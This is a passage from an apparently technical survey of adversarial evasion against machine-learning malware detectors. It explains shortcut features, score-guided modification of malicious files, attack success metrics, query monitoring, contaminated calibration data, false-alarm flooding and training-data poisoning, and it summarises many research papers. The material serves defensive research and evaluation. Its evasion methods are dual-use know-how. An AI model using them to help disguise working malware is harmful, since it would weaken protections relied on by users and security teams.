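New malware sometimes resembles harmless software by chance. An adversary can also create the resemblance deliberately, by changing a malicious file until its score falls below the detection threshold. Researchers call this evasion, and the usual explanation of why it works has three premises:

- A classifier measures features that tend to accompany harmful behaviour, not the behaviour itself.
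- An adversary can change many of these features without changing the behaviour.
- The classifier learned how much weight to give each feature from files that nobody had chosen to defeat it.

If all three premises are true, a program's score can fall a long way while the program remains just as harmful. The premises are matters of degree, because the score can fall further when the adversary can change more of the evidence.

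### A linear example

A linear classifier adds up a fixed weight for each trait that a file has. Suppose that it converts the sum to a score with the same formula as the decision trees described earlier, and that the threshold is 0.9. A malicious file has a sum of 6.9 and therefore a score of 0.999. Its author then adds traits that are common in harmless software, each with a weight of −1:

| Traits added | Sum | Score | Verdict |
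|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.999 | Malware |
| 1 | 5.9 | 0.997 | Malware |
| 2 | 4.9 | 0.993 | Malware |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.980 | Malware |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.948 | Malware |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.870 | Harmless |
| 8 | −1.1 | 0.250 | Harmless |

The program still does everything it did before. The first four traits barely lower the score, because the formula maps all large sums to values just below 1. The next four lower it by 0.70.

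Extra nines in a score therefore offer little protection. The odds implied by a score of 0.9999 are ten times those implied by 0.999, but the sum behind the score is only 2.3 higher (the natural logarithm of 10). The adversary would need eight traits instead of five to get below 0.9. If the vendor raised the threshold to 0.99 to reduce false alarms, three traits would be enough to get the original file below it.

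Evasion can also fail. Suppose that 6 of the 6.9 comes from features that the program needs in order to do harm, and that all the available harmless-looking traits together subtract at most 3. Even if the adversary removes the other 0.9, the sum is still at least 3, so the score is at least 0.95 and the classifier still detects the file. With a monotone classifier, which never lowers a score when a file gains a trait, adding harmless-looking traits couldn't reduce the score at all.

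### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that separates malicious from harmless files in the training data but has little to do with what makes a program harmful. The models that learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" relied on one. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, is another.

In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues trained a random forest on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. The model wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked harmless programs but 23.4% of packed ones. Such mistakes matter because up to half of the harmless programs that a security company had collected from its customers were packed.

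The researchers then packed the programs themselves. In the training set, they used four packers for the harmless programs and five others for the malicious ones. In the test set, they swapped the two groups of packers. Random guessing would have been right half the time, but the classifier's accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers, because it had learned to recognise the packers and almost nothing else.

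The classifier did much better when the harmless and malicious training files had been through the same packers. Even with no unpacked programs in the training set, it missed about 11% of the malware and flagged about 12% of the harmless programs. Packers evidently preserve some useful information, though Aghakhani and colleagues note that this information doesn't necessarily describe what a program does. The classifier also didn't generalize well to unfamiliar packers. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer out of the training set and tested the classifier on that packer's files, the false positive rate reached 44%, 47% and 83% for three of the packers.

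Finally, they wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. The classifier could no longer distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones, even after training on files from this packer. The programs still behaved the same when run, but static analysis could measure only the encrypted data.

Networks that read raw bytes can learn shortcuts too. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, examined MalConv using integrated gradients. The method moves gradually from an empty file to the real one and divides the resulting change in score among the bytes. The file's headers were credited with more of the change than its code or data. Some of the credit went to bytes in a header left over from DOS, a 1980s operating system. Modern Windows doesn't read most of that header.

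Later measurements were less one-sided. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, applied the same method to MalConv and a deeper network, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs. These are the average shares of the credit:

| Network | Files | Code | Unused gaps between sections | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Harmless | 54% | 26% | 5% |
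| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| Deeper network | Harmless | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| Deeper network | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

About half of the credit went to the code, so these networks do use it. But the gaps, which contain nothing that the program uses, received as much as 41% of the credit on harmless files. The sample was small, and the two studies added up the credits differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

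Even a classifier that relies on code may learn little about what the code does. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used the same collection of packed and unpacked programs as Aghakhani's team. They trained each neural network on 8,792 files. Half were packed malware, and the share of packed programs among the harmless half ranged from none to all. They then used a tool called TRUSTEE to build a small decision tree that imitated each network and showed which features mattered most.

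When none of the harmless programs were packed, the top feature in four of five runs was the string "QQSV". Its four bytes are also the machine code for four routine instructions that Microsoft's compiler often produces and that packing hides. They occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The feature indicated only which compiler a programmer had used and whether the code was still readable.

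Adding packed harmless programs to the training set weakened this shortcut, but the networks then relied mainly on byte patterns from the digital certificates that software companies use to sign their programs. These features show whether the bytes are present but not whether the signature is valid. Certificates remained the most important feature even when every program was packed. By Mohammed and Zhang's count, more than 85% of the important features across the experiments had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Boosted decision trees relied on mostly the same features.

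Their results on EMBER are less convincing. In two of three runs, the imitation tree depended almost entirely on a single feature, a different one each time. They conclude that the classifier itself depended on one feature. But the classifier consisted of 500 trees, and the difference between runs may instead mean that one small tree imitated it poorly.

### From features back to a working program

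An adversary can't edit a file's features directly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the actual programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier computes from them. Computing a program's features is easy, but there is usually no way to work backwards from a list of features to a program. A list may match many programs or none. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives this as one reason why attacks on malware classifiers are much harder than attacks in many other fields.

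The modified program has to meet four conditions:

- The adversary must be able to make the change. For example, adding something to a program may be possible when removing something is not.
- The program must still behave as intended. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests or on changes that are safe by design.
- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
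- The change must survive any processing before the classifier scores the file. A detector might, for instance, discard code that never runs.

Let z be the original program, z′ the modified one, and φ the function that computes a program's features. The adversary's problem is then to

minimise score(φ(z′)), subject to the four conditions on z′.

If x stands for the original features, φ(z), the new ones are

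φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change that the adversary wanted and η is a set of side effects. Suppose an adversary wants an app to contain a call to a function that is common in harmless apps. The call may need extra code and a further permission to work, and these change other features. In the linear example, if each added trait subtracts 1 but its side effects add 0.4, the adversary needs eight traits instead of five to get below the threshold. Side effects can also help the adversary, and it is generally impossible to calculate them exactly in advance.

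Pierazzi and colleagues proved that evasion is possible only if some permitted change to the features would lower the score enough. If a vendor could show that no such change exists, the classifier would be safe from any adversary under the same constraints. But even if one exists, there may be no working program with the changed features. Such a change guarantees evasion only if the adversary can also make any permitted change to the features exactly, without side effects. This is roughly true of images, where one pixel can be changed without affecting the others, but seldom true of programs, so experiments that alter only lists of features can exaggerate the danger.

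There is good evidence that many of a file's features can change while its behaviour stays the same. Ordinary packing changes many of them, yet when Aghakhani and colleagues compared packed programs with the originals, 94.6% still behaved the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded the Android classifier Drebin with every app that their tools managed to modify. They added only code that never runs, so the malicious part should have worked as before, but they checked this only by installing and starting the apps.

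They also evaded a hardened version of Drebin, which caps the weight of each feature so that an adversary has to change more of them. In the linear example, if no harmless-looking trait could subtract more than 0.25, getting below 0.9 would take 19 traits instead of five. They did have to change more features to evade the hardened version, but the apps' size and other general statistics were much the same as when they evaded the ordinary one, probably because one addition to a program can change many features at once. The number of features an adversary has to change is therefore a poor measure of effort.

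### What the training data leave out

Training weights a feature by how well it separates malicious from harmless training files, regardless of how easily an adversary could change it. Suppose 90% of malicious files and 10% of harmless ones contain code that sends saved passwords to a remote server, and the same percentages lack a product description. If the two traits occur independently within each class, each adds ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the sum when a file has it and subtracts 2.2 when it doesn't.

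Password-stealing spyware needs the first trait, but its author can easily remove the second. Removing it lowers the sum by 4.4, almost enough to bring the file in the linear example below the threshold. Nothing in the training data indicates that the first trait is essential to stealing passwords and the second is incidental.

Ordinary variation between files rarely exposes this weakness. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues added bytes to programs without affecting how they ran, then scored the modified files with MalConv. Random bytes made little difference, but the same number of bytes chosen to lower the score changed the verdict on more than half of the files. They argue that learning algorithms won't find the characteristics of malware that are hard to change unless their designers plan for it.

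Some training files were designed to evade detection. *Trident* cites research showing that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners and keep changing them until no product flags them. But these authors were trying to evade the products of the time, since the classifier did not exist yet. The files that evaded those products most successfully may also be mislabeled, because researchers usually take their labels from the same products' verdicts.

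More training data of the same kind may not help much. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, found that training a network on more than ten times as many files made little difference to its robustness. The network's design mattered more. All of their attacks worked well against MalConv, but only some worked well against a deeper network that preserves information about where patterns occur in the file. Because MalConv discards that information, irrelevant content elsewhere in a file can outweigh the evidence from the malicious code.

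### What the adversary can observe

How hard it is to find a successful change also depends on what the adversary knows about the classifier. There are three common levels of access:

- With white-box access, the adversary knows the features, the type of model and its weights.
- With score-only access, the adversary can submit files and see their scores, but not how the classifier computes them.
- With label-only access, the adversary sees only the verdict on each file.

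In the linear example, an adversary with white-box access can see which traits have negative weights without submitting any files. With score-only access, the adversary has to experiment, but a drop from 0.999 to 0.997 shows that the first trait helped. With label-only access, the adversary can't tell whether any of the first four traits helped, because the verdict is still "malware" after each one.

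An adversary who can't query the classifier may still know what kind of features it uses. The adversary can then train a substitute on similar data, find changes that fool the substitute, and hope the same changes fool the real classifier.

Pierazzi and colleagues assumed white-box access, although vendors keep their detectors secret. They were following a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box experiments are a good way to find out whether a weakness exists, but they don't show how easily an outsider would discover it.

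### Would behaviour be harder to change?

Most of these examples involve static features. Spyware has to read passwords and send them somewhere, so a detector that monitors those actions should be harder to evade.

*Trident* provides some of the best evidence for this view. It used Gemini 3, a large language model, to read sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs and write rules that describe their suspicious behaviour. It kept the 8,648 rules that worked reliably and matched none of about 7,000 harmless programs. If a later program matched only a few kinds of rule, Gemini read its report and decided whether it was malicious. The paper compared this system over 12 months with decision trees that used static features, without retraining either.

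The behavioural system missed less malware from new families than the trees did in 11 of the 12 months. In November 2019, for example, it missed 8% and the trees missed 47%. The difference was much smaller in most later months. On families from the training data, the trees' miss rate rose from under 5% to about 15% by the end of the year, while the behavioural system's stayed between 3% and 7%. But the behavioural system raised more false alarms, with an FPR of 0.24% against the trees' 0.10%. A majority vote among the trees, the rules and the language model gave the best results, with a TPR of 96.4% and an FPR of 0.03%.

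These results show that behaviour changes more slowly than static features as malware develops, but not how well the rules would work against an adversary trying to evade them. Most of the malware that the behavioural system missed had very short sandbox reports. Some of these programs had crashed, and others had probably detected the sandbox and done nothing suspicious. An adversary doesn't have to change a program's harmful behaviour if the program can delay it until the recording has stopped.

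Behavioural data also contain shortcuts. *Trident* mentions a collection of sandbox reports in which 3% contained the word "Spotify", and all of those were about malware. A classifier trained on this collection could easily learn to treat the word as a sign of malware. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that detectors trained on sandbox records did far worse on real users' computers. Training on records from such computers helped, but results were still well below what earlier evaluations had suggested.

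An attacker can also change a program's recorded behaviour without changing the harm it does. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) studied two neural networks that read the sequence of system functions a program calls. Removing or altering existing calls would interfere with what the program does, but adding calls need not. With suitable additions, the networks classified up to 99% of the modified malware as harmless.

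The attack was harder than it looks from this figure, because malware often behaves differently each time it runs, so a change that works for one recording may fail on the next. Digregorio and colleagues therefore recorded several runs of each program before choosing the additions. Even then, only 89% of the modified programs kept their original behaviour.

Extra calls can mislead a network that classifies the whole sequence. They should have less effect on a rule that checks only whether a program has, for example, deleted the user's backups, because later calls don't change whether it did. However, *Trident* did not test its rules against added calls, and a long record of harmless activity might still influence the language model that decides the uncertain cases.

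## Experiments on evading confident detections

Most evasion experiments start with malware that a classifier detects. Researchers modify each file, score it again and check whether the new score is below the threshold. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of these files for which the attack produces an undetected version.

Suppose that two classifiers face the same 1,000 malicious files. Classifier A detects 900 of them, and an attack gets 450 of these past it, so the attack success rate is 50%. Classifier B detects only 500, and the attack gets 200 of these past it, a rate of 40%. B looks more robust, but A still catches 450 files after the attack and B only 300. Files that a classifier misses from the start don't count towards the success rate, so readers also need to know the TPR:

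TPR after the attack = original TPR × (1 − attack success rate)

This gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% for B, assuming that the files each classifier missed at first stay undetected.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares several defences by attacking only files that every version of the classifier detects. All the versions are therefore tested on the same files, but malware that only the better detectors catch is left out.

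### Why success rates are hard to compare

Success rates against the same kind of classifier can vary widely. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) lists three earlier attacks using Windows malware that succeeded against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, on 11%, 33% and 98% of files. Some attacks are better than others, but researchers also count successes in different ways.

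An attack's success rate depends partly on whether the calculation includes files that the attack could not improve at all. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.7% for one attack if these files count as failures, and 97.2% if they are excluded.

An attacker who can keep trying is also more likely to evade detection. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) attacked each file ten times because the same attack could fail once and succeed the next time. With one version of their attack on one network, a single attempt succeeded 50% of the time, but at least 92% of the files evaded the network in one or more of the ten attempts.

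With enough changes, an attack on an undefended classifier may succeed on every file. This happened in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which therefore also reports success by the number of bytes changed. The paper acknowledges that this measure is imperfect, since a malware author can change any number of bytes as long as the program still works. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which covers machine learning in general, notes that some attacks use far more restarts or classifier queries than others. Comparing attacks without a common limit on computing time favours those that use more of it.

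Success also depends on the detection threshold, on how much access the adversary has to the classifier, and on whether the researchers checked that the modified files still work.

### Random changes and guided changes

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring robustness separately from accuracy. They tested detectors on ordinary files, modified the files and tested again. A detector whose verdicts often change is brittle, even if it classified every original file correctly.

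In one experiment, researchers made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, using changes that should not affect what a program does. Only 20 files got past MalConv, and only 3 got past a simpler model based on short byte sequences. Four antivirus products did much worse, each missing between 130 and 783 files. The product that missed 783 had the highest original true positive rate of all the detectors, 99.5%.

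Part of the learned models' advantage may come from their low thresholds, because it is harder to push a file's score below a low threshold. These models flagged 8% and 9% of harmless files, which no antivirus company would accept. But the product with the highest TPR also flagged 5.7% of harmless files, so its threshold probably explains little of its poor result.

The few files that evaded the learned models had scored close to the threshold before they were modified, and the modifications changed the models' confidence by less than 1% on average. A high score was therefore a good sign that a detection would survive random changes to the file.

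Fleshman and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, adding the same malicious code to 13,560 harmless programs. MalConv wrongly flagged 17.6% of the programs before the change and correctly flagged only 18.8% afterwards. A model trained specifically to recognise programs altered in this way was right 97.6% of the time, so the files did contain evidence of the change. The ordinary models had not learned to detect it because the original training data contained too few such programs.

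However, malware authors can use a classifier's response to guide their changes to a file instead of making them at random. Lucas and colleagues compared the two approaches by attacking three networks that read raw bytes, using 100 malicious files that scored above the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they first made 200 random variants of each file, no more than four of the 100 files got past any of the networks.

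They then let the attack keep only changes that helped it, judging by the score alone. Within three attempts, 95 of the files got past MalConv, 92 got past AvastNet and 59 got past the third network. The comparison somewhat favors the guided attack, because the random variants had to get below the lower threshold for an FPR of 1%, but the difference is far too large for the threshold to be the likely explanation. MalConv had detected 96.1% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%. If the 100 files were typical, its TPR after the attack would be about 5% by the formula above.

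Public competitions tested the same weakness with outside attackers. In August 2019 the security company Endgame gave participants 50 malicious Windows files and three classifiers to evade: MalConv, a version of MalConv designed to consider only evidence of malice, and a set of boosted decision trees. The organisers ran every submission in a sandbox and accepted it only if it left the same traces as the original. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) report in *Shallow Security* that their team got all 50 files past all three classifiers.

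They give the scores for one of the files, a program that lets an attacker control the victim's computer:

| Classifier | Original score | Score after modification |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.9999 | 0.19 |
| MalConv, evidence of malice only | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Decision trees | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The decision trees' confidence scores were almost as high for the wrong verdicts on the modified files as for the correct verdicts on the originals. Most of the modified files were at least twice as large as the originals, which could make them harder to distribute.

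### Do very high scores protect a detection?

Fifty files are too few to show whether the score predicts which detections will survive an attack. *PhantomCall* (2026) examines this question with thousands of files. Its attack adds functions that run but don't affect what the program does, which changes both the file's bytes and its function call graph. The only information the attacker has about the classifier is the score of each modified file, which it uses to choose further changes.

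The paper tested the attack on MalConv, on the graph network MalGraph and on SAFE+GNN, a network that uses only the call graph. Each classifier had one threshold for a target FPR of 0.1% and another for 1%. The malicious files dated from 2025, and the classifiers detected all of them before the attack. These are the attack success rates, with the number of files in brackets:

| Classifier | Target FPR | All files, best version | Scored 0.95 or more | Scored 0.99 or more | Scored 0.999 or more |
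|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% (559) | 100% (559) | 100% (223) | 100% (40) |
| MalConv | 1% | 99.5% (3,662) | 98.5% (595) | 99.1% (213) | 97.4% (39) |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 96.8% (2,605) | 95.7% (2,431) | 89.1% (862) | 86.4% (574) |
| MalGraph | 1% | 96.9% (3,234) | 91.3% (1,806) | 85.0% (632) | 81.0% (399) |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 97.4% (1,000) | 97.4% (1,000) | 97.4% (1,000) | 98.0% (930) |
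| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 85.0% (1,000) | 84.5% (963) | 84.0% (899) | 83.6% (822) |

The best version of the attack succeeded on 85% to 100% of the files. It still succeeded on at least 84.5% of files that first scored 0.95 or more, and on at least 81% of those that scored 0.999 or more. A vendor could not have made these classifiers safe by trusting only their most confident detections.

The scores still gave some indication of robustness, most clearly for MalGraph. At the 1% setting, weaker versions of the attack failed on about 6% of all files but on 19% of those MalGraph scored 0.999 or more. Attacks on these high-scoring files thus failed about three times as often, although most still succeeded. The breakdown by score seems to come from a slightly weaker version of the attack, because it includes about 157 failures among files scored 0.95 or more, whereas the best version failed on only 99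 files in total.

SAFE+GNN gave most files a score of at least 0.999, so its scores could hardly separate robust detections from fragile ones. MalConv gave only about 40 files a score that high, too few to detect a small effect.

The malware was also familiar, since between 95% and 97% of the attacked files with a known family belonged to families in SAFE+GNN's training data. The network classified these files with great confidence, and often correctly for malware a year newer than its training data, but its verdicts were still not robust.

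The attack depended heavily on feedback from the classifier. When a single random choice at each place in the program replaced the repeated search, the success rate against MalConv fell from 100% to 74% at the 0.1% setting and from 99% to 38% at the 1% setting. Two off-the-shelf packing tools, which change files without any feedback, got less than 4% of the files past MalConv or MalGraph. As in the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, the choice of changes mattered more than whether the file had changed at all.

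These conditions favour the attacker. The attacker sees scores, which products don't necessarily reveal. The paper left out packed malware and programs that lacked the kind of function call its attack needs. All three classifiers are research models that work alone. Three commercial antivirus products caught more than four-fifths of a sample of the evasive files. The results are good evidence that a high score from these classifiers doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't measure how often the attack would succeed against a complete product.

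### The effect of a stricter threshold

The detection threshold is higher at a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% than at 1%, so a modified file's score doesn't have to drop as much to fall below it, and evasion should be easier.

For SAFE+GNN it clearly was, with success rates of 97.4% and 85.0%. For MalGraph, the best version of the attack did equally well at both settings. This doesn't mean that the threshold was irrelevant, because an attack that pushes most scores far down will get them below either threshold. Weaker attacks on the same classifiers were more sensitive to it:

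| Classifier | Attack | Success at 0.1% FPR | Success at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | Best version | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| MalGraph | MalGuise, an earlier attack | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| MalGraph | Without repeated search | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| MalConv | Best version | 100% | 99.5% |
| MalConv | Without repeated search | 73.5% | 37.9% |

A stricter threshold can also save the attacker time without changing the success rate much. One version of the attack in *PhantomCall* produced 1,234 evasive files an hour against MalConv at the 0.1% setting, but only 245 at the 1% setting. Its success rates at those settings were 100% and 98.3%.

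The two settings did not use the same files, so the comparison is less exact. Any file that scores above the stricter threshold also scores above the looser one. If both MalGraph pools had come from the same collection without further selection, the 1% pool would have contained every file in the 0.1% pool. But the 1% pool had only 1,806 files that scored 0.95 or more, while the 0.1% pool had 2,431. The pools are more alike when limited to these high-scoring files, and the attack then did better at the stricter setting, with 95.7% against 91.3%. The difference could still come partly from the files.

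The thresholds are also uncertain. Those for SAFE+GNN are based on 7,886 harmless files, which is too few to measure an FPR of 0.1% even to within 50%.

Attack success rates also leave out the malware that a strict threshold misses without any attack, because they count only files that the model detected before modification. In the pools for MalConv, 3,662 files scored above the threshold at the 1% setting and only 559 at the 0.1% setting. If both pools came from the same collection, as the paper's description suggests, the stricter threshold removed about 85% of MalConv's detections before anybody modified a file.

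A vendor could instead lower the threshold to make evasion harder. Lucas and colleagues tested this by requiring modified files to score below a threshold so low that it would flag about a third of harmless files. The attacker also knew the networks' weights. The share of files that evaded detection in at least one of ten attempts fell only from 100% to 99% for MalConv and from 100% to 95% for AvastNet. In the 2019 competition, MalConv flagged 71% of the 448 programs in a fresh Windows installation, but the winning files still evaded it.

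### Whether the evasive files still work

Lucas and colleagues tested on a small scale whether their modified programs still worked. They ran ten malicious programs in a sandbox before and after modifying them, and found that all ten still tried to access the same files, servers and system settings. They also modified ordinary software, including a stress-testing tool, and confirmed that it still worked.

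*PhantomCall* checked whether 1,706 evasive files still behaved like their originals. It ran each original twice and its modified version once, recording the system functions that the program called. A modified file passed if its record differed from the original's by less than a limit based on the normal variation between two runs of the same program. Between 86% and 97% of the evasive files passed, depending on the classifier and threshold.

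Multiplying these shares by the best attack success rates gives a rough estimate that the attack produced an undetected, working file for between 82% and 91% of the originally detected files, if the tested files were typical. They may not have been, because the paper tested only malware that called at least 20 system functions in both original runs. This requirement would have excluded programs that do almost nothing in a sandbox, even if they do more on a victim's computer.

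Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that earlier Android studies greatly overestimated the success of attacks because their tests were too weak. Many checked only that an app could be installed and started. An app can pass such a test even if its malicious part, which often runs in the background, has stopped working. Some earlier attacks also added large pieces of harmless apps, and the modified apps often could not be reassembled.

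Scano and colleagues compared the activity logs of the original and modified apps, along with the system functions the apps called while running. With more precise changes, they still evaded four detectors at high rates after only a few queries. Under better tests, older attacks may succeed less often than reported, but that would not show that Android classifiers are robust.

There is less evidence on Linux malware. Hrdonka and Jureček trained MalConv on 882 Linux programs, half of them malicious. In testing, it detected 155 of 160 other malicious programs. Their attack got 105 of those 155 past it, a success rate of 67.7%, and reduced the malware score by an average of 0.50.

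Adding text typical of harmless programs worked about as well as the full attack, but a version that relied mainly on random data succeeded on only 3.9% of the files. Replacing the program's instructions with equivalent ones got no files past the network. Hrdonka and Jureček designed their changes to preserve behaviour but report no test of whether the modified programs still ran, so the share of working evasive files may be lower than 67.7%.

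They also propose reporting the share of modified files that score below each possible threshold, instead of just one. Readers could then see whether an attack only just gets files past a detector or also works against a much lower threshold. An average fall in score of 0.50 can't show this, because every score could have fallen by 0.50, or half could have fallen from 1 to 0 while the rest stayed the same.

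Attackers can also use large language models to rewrite a program's code. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Akil and colleagues in which rewriting individual functions had a success rate of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector. A mistake by the language model can break the code that does the harm. This risk is smaller for attacks that only add material, because they leave most of that code in place.

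## Attacks on scores, thresholds and training data

An evasion attack changes a malicious file but not the detector, and the attacker can use the detector's scores to guide the changes. An attacker can also influence the files that a vendor uses to train the classifier and set its threshold.

### The score as feedback

As in the linear example, an attacker who can see the score can tell whether a change helped, even when the verdict stays the same. Hiding the score should therefore make evasion harder.

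In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker sees only the target detector's verdicts. The attacker first trains a substitute detector on separate data. A program then learns by trial and error against the substitute which pieces of harmless code to add to malicious apps and when to submit the result. The attacker then applies the learned strategy to the real detector, with at most 20 submissions per app.

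The attack succeeded on 78.8% of the malware across seven Android detectors and three feature sets, using an average of 7.4 submissions per app. The success rate was 96.6% when the substitute closely matched the target, and 73.0% when the two differed in design, features and training period.

The target's verdicts helped the attacker even without scores. When the attacker perfected each app on the substitute and then tried it on the target without further changes, only 43.3% evaded detection. Three earlier attacks, guided by the substitute's scores because the target's were hidden, succeeded on 57% to 65% of the apps. Random choices did about as well, at 59.4%, so many of the apps were easy to disguise with the available code.

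McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that all the detectors had caught, and they calculated how each addition would change an app's features instead of running the modified apps. Another test covered undefended detectors over three years. Attackers with full access evaded detection 99.9% of the time, and those who saw only verdicts did so 93.9% of the time. Full access includes more than the score, so hiding the score alone may help even less than this difference suggests.

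A vendor could also round its scores. With two decimals, adding the first trait in the linear example would leave the score at 1.00, but adding two traits at once would lower it to 0.99. Rounding forces an attacker to make larger changes between submissions, but it doesn't remove the feedback. It also makes the score less useful to analysts deciding which files to examine first.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

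A vendor can also restrict how often someone submits files. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that flagged submissions are worse for an attacker than others, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They designed attacks that need 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged submissions than earlier ones. Some of these attacks compensate with more unflagged queries, which *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) puts at millions for every hundred flagged ones.

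*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders. But an attack that averages 7.4 submissions per app could stay well below that if the attacker has only a few apps to disguise.

Monitoring looks for connections between submissions instead of just counting them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed it in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* as a way to catch attackers while they are still searching for a version that works. They also introduced query blinding, a countermeasure that disguises the attacker's queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that when a defence flags queries that resemble earlier ones, catching more attacks also means wrongly flagging more legitimate users. For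 example, a programmer who scans every new build of a program also submits a series of similar files.

*MalProtect* (2023) describes a monitor for malware detectors. Without monitoring, an attack that used only the detectors' output evaded them more than 70% of the time on average. With earlier monitors, it usually still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and with MalProtect, at most about 18%. However, this attack made random changes, and a learned strategy that needs few queries could be harder to notice.

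Monitoring also requires the queries to reach the vendor. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) disconnected 14 Android antivirus products from the internet, and real-time protection still worked in nine. An attacker could test files on such a product without the vendor knowing.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose again that a vendor wants an FPR of 0.1% and sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score among 100,000 supposedly harmless files. If 60 of them are really malware with very high scores, only 40 harmless files reach the threshold. The actual FPR is then 0.04%, and the threshold might be 0.98 instead of 0.95, so the product misses all malware that scores between those two values. With 100 such files, the threshold would be higher than the score of every harmless file. The vendor may not notice this, because customers report fewer false alarms.

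Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on detectors that look for unusual examples. The table shows their average results on six image collections with a target FPR of 1%. Detections are given as a rough share of what the same detector would have caught with a clean calibration set:

| Contaminated share of calibration set | Realised FPR | Detections | Detections after checking 50 examples |
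|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 86% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 65% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 51% | 91% |

For the last column, they checked the 50 highest-scoring calibration examples by hand and removed only those that did not belong. Deleting the highest-scoring examples without checking them overcorrected, raising the FPR to between 1.7% and 3.6%.

Nobody had planted the contamination in these experiments to defeat the detector. Malware researchers also end up with contaminated data by accident. *MEADE* (2018), which describes a detector for malicious email attachments, reports signs of malicious content in most of the apparent false alarms its researchers examined. They suspected that many were new attacks that every antivirus vendor had missed, which would make their measured FPR too high.

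A deliberate attack is plausible but harder. The attacker would need malware that scores high on this classifier but is labeled harmless by the vendor's other checks. Harmless programs that look malicious to the classifier might be easier to plant. Sixty of them would raise the threshold just as much, and checking the labels would not remove them because the labels are correct.

A vendor can reduce the risk by using calibration files from sources that outsiders can't add to, or by limiting how many come from any one source. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) offers a more formal defence, which assumes an attacker has altered up to a certain number of calibration examples and corrects the threshold for the worst case. In the example above, a vendor allowing for 60 planted files could set the threshold at the 160th-highest score. If nobody had planted any, the FPR would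 rise to 0.16%.

### Flooding operators with false alarms

An attacker without access to the calibration files could send a company hundreds of harmless files that its detector flags, until its analysts choose a less sensitive setting or stop reading the alerts. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, incident-response teams already call false positives the main problem with their tools.

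Lan and colleagues showed that the first half of this attack works. They altered 160 harmless apps so that antivirus products would mistake them for malware and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 products flagged each app. Operators would plausibly respond by loosening their settings, but the experiment did not test this.

Loosening a detector's threshold to stop false alarms can make it miss a lot of malware. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless files that a commercial detector kept flagging through several versions. The detector looked for malicious macros, which are small programs inside documents. Loosening the threshold enough to clear those files would have meant treating almost every file as harmless. Allowlisting the exact files by their hashes is safer, as is grouping similar alerts so that an analyst can dismiss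 them together.

### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning means adding or changing training files to influence what a classifier learns. Security companies often train on files from services that accept uploads from anyone, so an outsider may be able to poison a classifier without breaking into the company's systems.

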